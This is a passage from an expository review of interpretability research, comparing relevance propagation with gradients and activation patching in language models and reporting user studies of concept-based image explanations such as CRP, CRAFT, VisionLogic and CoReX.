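But when Li put the predicted amounts back into the model, the margin graph predicted the effect on subject-verb agreement less accurately than the ordinary graph. The swapped features represented a larger change than the one in the model's activations. In the example, a score moved by only 0.2, yet another feature replaced one of the two active ones. Part of the apparent effect of one feature on another may therefore come from how the autoencoder describes the activations. Li tested the output on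 only one task and one pair, and the problem depends on the selection rule. In an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features that appeared or disappeared accounted for only 5% of the squared change. For the number of changes Li timed, rerunning the model was also faster than computing the margin graph.

### Does relevance predict the effect of a change?

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, the software library for AttnLRP, describes relevance as showing exactly how important each neuron is. If "important" refers to the effect of changing a neuron, we can test this claim as the previous section proposed, by comparing relevance with the effects measured when a neuron's value is replaced with one from a real input. Activation patching measures these effects in language models.

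Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, made this comparison for whole components of a model rather than for concepts. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ:

effect ≈ (new value − old value) × ρ,  where ρ = relevance / old value

They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The other prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two people. These are some of the correlations between the estimated and measured effects, with the gradient estimate first and the relevance estimate second:

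| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

Relevance did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. This is the most direct evidence that relevance can predict the effect of a change. But agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, and a correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size.

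The result is also specific to the rules used. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so they didn't test AttnLRP's treatment of softmax. On GPT-2, their estimate differs from the gradient only in treating the divisor in the rescaling as a constant and the nonlinear function in each MLP as multiplication by a fixed number.

We can see the effect of the latter in a single unit. GPT-2's nonlinear function turns an input of 1 into 0.84, and its slope there is 1.08. If we set the input to 0, the output falls by 0.84, which the LRP coefficient predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 1.08. But if we raise the input from 1 to 3, the output rises by 2.15, and the gradient's prediction of 2.17 is closer than LRP's 1.68. Neither is better for every change, so the argument for relevance depends on how well it does in tests like the one above.

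The advantage is smaller for sparse autoencoder features. In Pythia-70M, feature circuits found with relevance preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as those found with integrated gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that relevance was slightly better than integrated gradients for features of MLP outputs, but no better for features of the residual stream. In both studies, however, integrated gradients took ten steps, while relevance needed a single backward pass.

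### What the features leave out

Every score for a feature leaves out the error term ε. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Li measured between 6% and 22% in public autoencoders for Pythia models. As explained for FACE in the previous section, even a small reconstruction error can change the output a lot.

Marks and colleagues therefore treat each error term as another component of the circuit, with its own estimated effect. This keeps the calculation complete, but nobody knows what the error terms represent, as with the complement in MCD. When the researchers removed the residual stream's error terms, the model's performance collapsed, and even large circuits could not restore it. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. FaCT avoids such error terms, but only in networks built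 for the purpose.

Another option is to use the model's own neurons, which have no reconstruction error. This looked impractical given the 1,500 neurons in the earlier comparison. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons, because they counted an MLP's outputs rather than its hidden units. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes single units more likely to carry meaning, and then mixes the units to produce its outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When the researchers also replaced integrated gradients with relevance, about 200 hidden units were enough to reproduce almost all of the preference for the correct verb, which is comparable to the results with sparse autoencoder features.

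They also traced how a version of this model answers the question about Dallas. They used relevance to identify 257 neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor chosen for that group. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Interventions on every group except "state" changed the top answer, although the "state" neurons had passed the same relevance threshold. The six groups leave out the other 234 neurons, so using neurons removes the reconstruction error but still leaves much of the computation unexplained.

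## What people can do with each kind of explanation

A faithful score is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some researchers have therefore tested how well people given concept-based explanations perform tasks such as detecting that a network relies on a flaw in its training data or predicting how it will label a new picture. The results depend heavily on the task, and in one case people did better without any explanation.

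### Detecting a known flaw

Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They then showed people explanations for pictures with the border and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction.

Each participant saw explanations from only one of five methods. Four of these were heat maps: integrated gradients, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), Grad-CAM and ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The fifth was Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which combined conditional heat maps with reference examples chosen by Relevance Maximization. For each method, the researchers recruited 25 non-experts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in September 2022. These are the shares of correct answers for the two best methods and the worst:

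| Explanation | When the border mattered | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CRP's overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of every other method.

With all five methods, people found it easier to notice the border's influence than to rule it out. Even with CRP, they said the border influenced the network in more than a quarter of the cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, they did so in almost half.

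People's confidence and clarity ratings were poor guides to which explanations helped them most. Their average confidence was about 77% with integrated gradients, the worst method, and 76% with CRP, the best. They rated the heat maps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest explanations and CRP as the least clear, perhaps because CRP gave them more to look at.

The comparison with LRP is especially informative because CRP starts from the same relevance. Either CRP's separate maps for each channel or its example pictures could explain the improvement over LRP, and the study can't show which.

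Above all, the study compared CRP only with heat maps. No participant saw the same channels ranked by occlusion or Sobol indices, or a TCAV score for "black border". TCAV would have suited this task well, since the question named the concept and example pictures with borders are easy to make. The result is therefore good evidence that showing people concepts helps them, but not that concept relevance helps them more than concept importance.

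Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the border in advance and differences in the participants' technical background may have affected the results. They also write that they chose 25 people per method so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. If they looked at the results before choosing that number, the significance tests overstate the evidence. But CRP's lead over Grad-CAM, 14 points in one column and 20 in the other, is probably too large for this to explain.

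### Predicting the next answer

A more demanding test is whether people can apply what they learn from explanations to new images. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT this way, following a procedure that some of them had published in 2021. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without explanations. The *utility* of a method is the participants' average accuracy divided by that of people who had seen the predictions but no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

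There were three tasks. In the first, people had to discover a bias in a network that distinguished huskies from wolves. The second used pictures of leaves, where untrained people find it hard to see what the network relies on. The third involved complicated errors by a network that distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. For each concept-based method and task, the researchers analysed data from 22 to 32 people, also from Mechanical Turk. These are the utilities:

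| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six heat maps | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On images of huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. On images of leaves, CRAFT helped only slightly more than the best heat maps. On images of foxes, it appeared to make people's predictions worse, with 52% correct compared with 60% without explanations. Fel and colleagues note that no method had yet beaten the baseline on this task. One possible reason is that the network's errors followed no simple visual rule, so the explanations led people to apply a wrong one.

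In the second row, people saw the concepts for the class but no maps of where each concept appeared in an image. Seeing the maps helped in the task with huskies and wolves but made little difference in the other tasks.

CRAFT did better than ACE in all three tasks, but we can't attribute this to its Sobol indices, because ACE differs both in how it scores concepts (with TCAV) and in how it extracts them.

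A separate experiment tested whether people could recognise the concepts. The 73 volunteers, about half of whom worked in machine learning, tried to find the one image crop in each set of five that belonged to a different concept. Laypeople succeeded 61% of the time with ordinary concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts that CRAFT extracts from an earlier layer. The experts' improvement, from 70% to 75%, was not statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or with the broader concept it came from, participants chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time, partly because a sub-concept is a narrower group of similar images. Like the recognition test for HU-MCD, the experiment shows that people can see what the examples have in common, but not that they can predict what the network will do.

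### A direct comparison of concept methods

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the utility test to compare its own method with ACE and CRAFT in a study of 465 people. The method ranks the units of the last hidden layer by their contribution to the logit and keeps only as many of the top units as the final layer needs to reach the same prediction. To locate the concept for each unit, it intervenes on the image, blurring parts of it until the unit's activation falls below a threshold, and shows people the region that caused the drop.

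VisionLogic had higher utility than ACE and CRAFT in all three tasks. The difference was significant for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers, but not for kit foxes and red foxes. In the fox task, people again did best without explanations.

This comes close to the comparison missing from the CRP study. In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution equals its LRP-0 relevance, while ACE and CRAFT use importance scores. But the three methods also differ in what they treat as a concept and how they display it, so the difference in scores may not be the reason for the better result. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to show every group the same concepts and pictures and change only the ranking.

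VisionLogic's selection of units may still matter to users because it keeps the explanation short and leaves out concepts that are present but contribute little. For a typical image, it selected one unit in a ResNet-50 and three in a vision transformer. For one class, a unit of the transformer was active in 78% of the images, but VisionLogic selected it in only 10%.

Utilities from different studies are not directly comparable, even for tasks with the same name. ACE had a utility of 1.15 for huskies and wolves in Fel and colleagues' study and 1.01 in this one. People without explanations predicted the fox network correctly 60% of the time in the earlier study and 86% here. With an 86% baseline, even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.17.

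### Tracing a watermark

In the border study, people knew which flaw to look for. Achtibat and colleagues also investigated a flaw that nobody had planted. VGG-16 correctly labelled a photograph as "safe", but the heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark.

They ranked the channels of a late layer by their relevance within this band. The top channels, including channel 361 from the section on what a concept is, mostly detected written characters. This suggested, but did not establish, that the network recognised safes by their watermarks.

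To test this, the researchers switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels had supported the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. (In another example, the researchers found that the network did depend strongly on such an artefact.)

The relevance scores and the intervention are consistent. Suppose the logit for "safe" is 12, with 3 coming from the watermark channels, and the next class has a logit of 5. Without these channels, "safe" still leads by 9 to 5. Relevance measures how much of the logit came through the watermark channels, and switching them off shows whether the other channels are enough to produce the same answer.

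The researchers then started from channel 361 and looked for the classes in which it was most relevant. These included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", whose photographs contained similar watermarks, often so faint that people would overlook them. Conditional heat maps confirmed that the relevance came from the characters.

Since the same channel also detects whiskers and spider webs, removing it completely could harm predictions that legitimately depend on it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the network separately for each affected class.

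Relevance suits this kind of search because it is quick to compute for many images and classes. But a high relevance for "mop" doesn't show that the network would fail to recognise a mop without the watermark. To find out, someone would have to switch the channels off, as the researchers did for the safe.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine both kinds of evidence in one map. They first multiply a map of where the concept is present by a map of its LRP relevance. They then weight the result by

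w = (p − p′) / p

where p is the probability of the class and p′ is the probability after they blank out the region that shows the concept. If blanking out a watermark lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.76, its weight is 0.05, so it almost disappears from the final map. This helps someone who wants to see only what the prediction depended on. But someone checking the training data for watermarks would be better served by the two scores separately, because a replaceable watermark can have high relevance and still get a low weight.

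### Why a teapot and not a vase?

People often want to know why a network chose one class rather than another. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes how to answer this with CRP. To explain why a VGG-16 recognised a teapot, the method finds the photograph of a vase that produces the most similar activations. It then ranks the channels for both images by relevance, discards those the images share, and lists the rest. The explanation has the form "a teapot rather than a vase, because it contains these concepts and lacks those".

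The layer has 512 channels, so the list could be very long. The researchers therefore divided the ranking into four bands, each with a quarter of the total relevance, and built a separate explanation from each:

| Relevance band | Median number of concepts in the explanation |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 17 |
| Second quarter | 40 |
| Third quarter | 78 |
| Lowest quarter | 100 |

Keeping only the most relevant concepts shortens the explanation, but this follows largely from how the researchers defined the bands. Suppose one channel has a relevance of 10, two have 5 each and twenty have 1 each, for a total of 40, or 10 per band. The first band then contains one channel, the second two, and the other two bands ten each. The same would happen with any score concentrated in a few concepts, so the result isn't evidence that relevance is better than importance for this purpose.

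The researchers assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand, but they didn't test this with people. A list of 17 concepts is still long, particularly if the user has to work out each one from pictures. Turning the images upside down had little effect on the length of the explanations. The effect of noise is unclear, because the paper reports shorter explanations for noisy images in its results section but longer ones in its discussion. Length is also a limited measure, since two lists of 17 concepts can have nothing in common.

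### Relations between concepts

A list of concepts can't distinguish two pictures that contain the same parts in different arrangements. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with CoReX, which adds spatial relations to the concepts from CRP.

CoReX keeps the channels whose relevance exceeds a threshold and outlines the region where each one is relevant. It then records the spatial relations between the outlines, such as whether one lies above or to the right of another. Finally, it uses *inductive logic programming*, a technique that learns logical rules from examples, to search for rules that separate the images the network assigned to one class from those it assigned to the other. One such rule is that a picture shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both have positive relevance.

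However, this rule holds only for teapots that face right, and Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that it describes just one group of pictures. The network may well recognise a spout on either side, in which case the rule describes how the teapots happen to face in these photographs rather than what the network requires.

The researchers tested CoReX on teapots and vases, male and female faces, healthy and cancerous tissue, and "Picasso" faces, with the eyes, nose and mouth in their normal places or swapped. The rules matched the network's classifications on 98.6% to 100% of the images. However, they seem to have measured this on the same images they used to learn the rules, so the match may be lower on new ones.

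After switching off the concepts with too little relevance to be considered, they also switched off those that appeared in the rules. On the Picasso faces, this reduced the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.30 on training images and to 0.67 on test images. On the other datasets, the score fell by at most 0.06, and for teapots and vases it didn't fall at all. The network lost less information on these datasets because their rules contained fewer concepts. But a concept can also help to describe a prediction without the network depending on it, as with the watermark on the safe.

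The Picasso faces are the best argument for including relations in explanations. The normal and scrambled faces contain the same parts, and the network distinguished them almost perfectly, so it must have used how the parts were arranged. Ranking eyes, noses and mouths by relevance or importance could not explain that.

Finzel and colleagues give examples of how someone might use these rules, but they did not test whether the rules help people understand a network better. The network recognised a teapot in one photograph, but the best rule didn't apply because the spout was not among the most relevant concepts. The researchers suspect that a tree in the picture interfered. In another photograph, the network labelled a man as female, but none of the rules for "female" applied, which would give a person reason to check the prediction.
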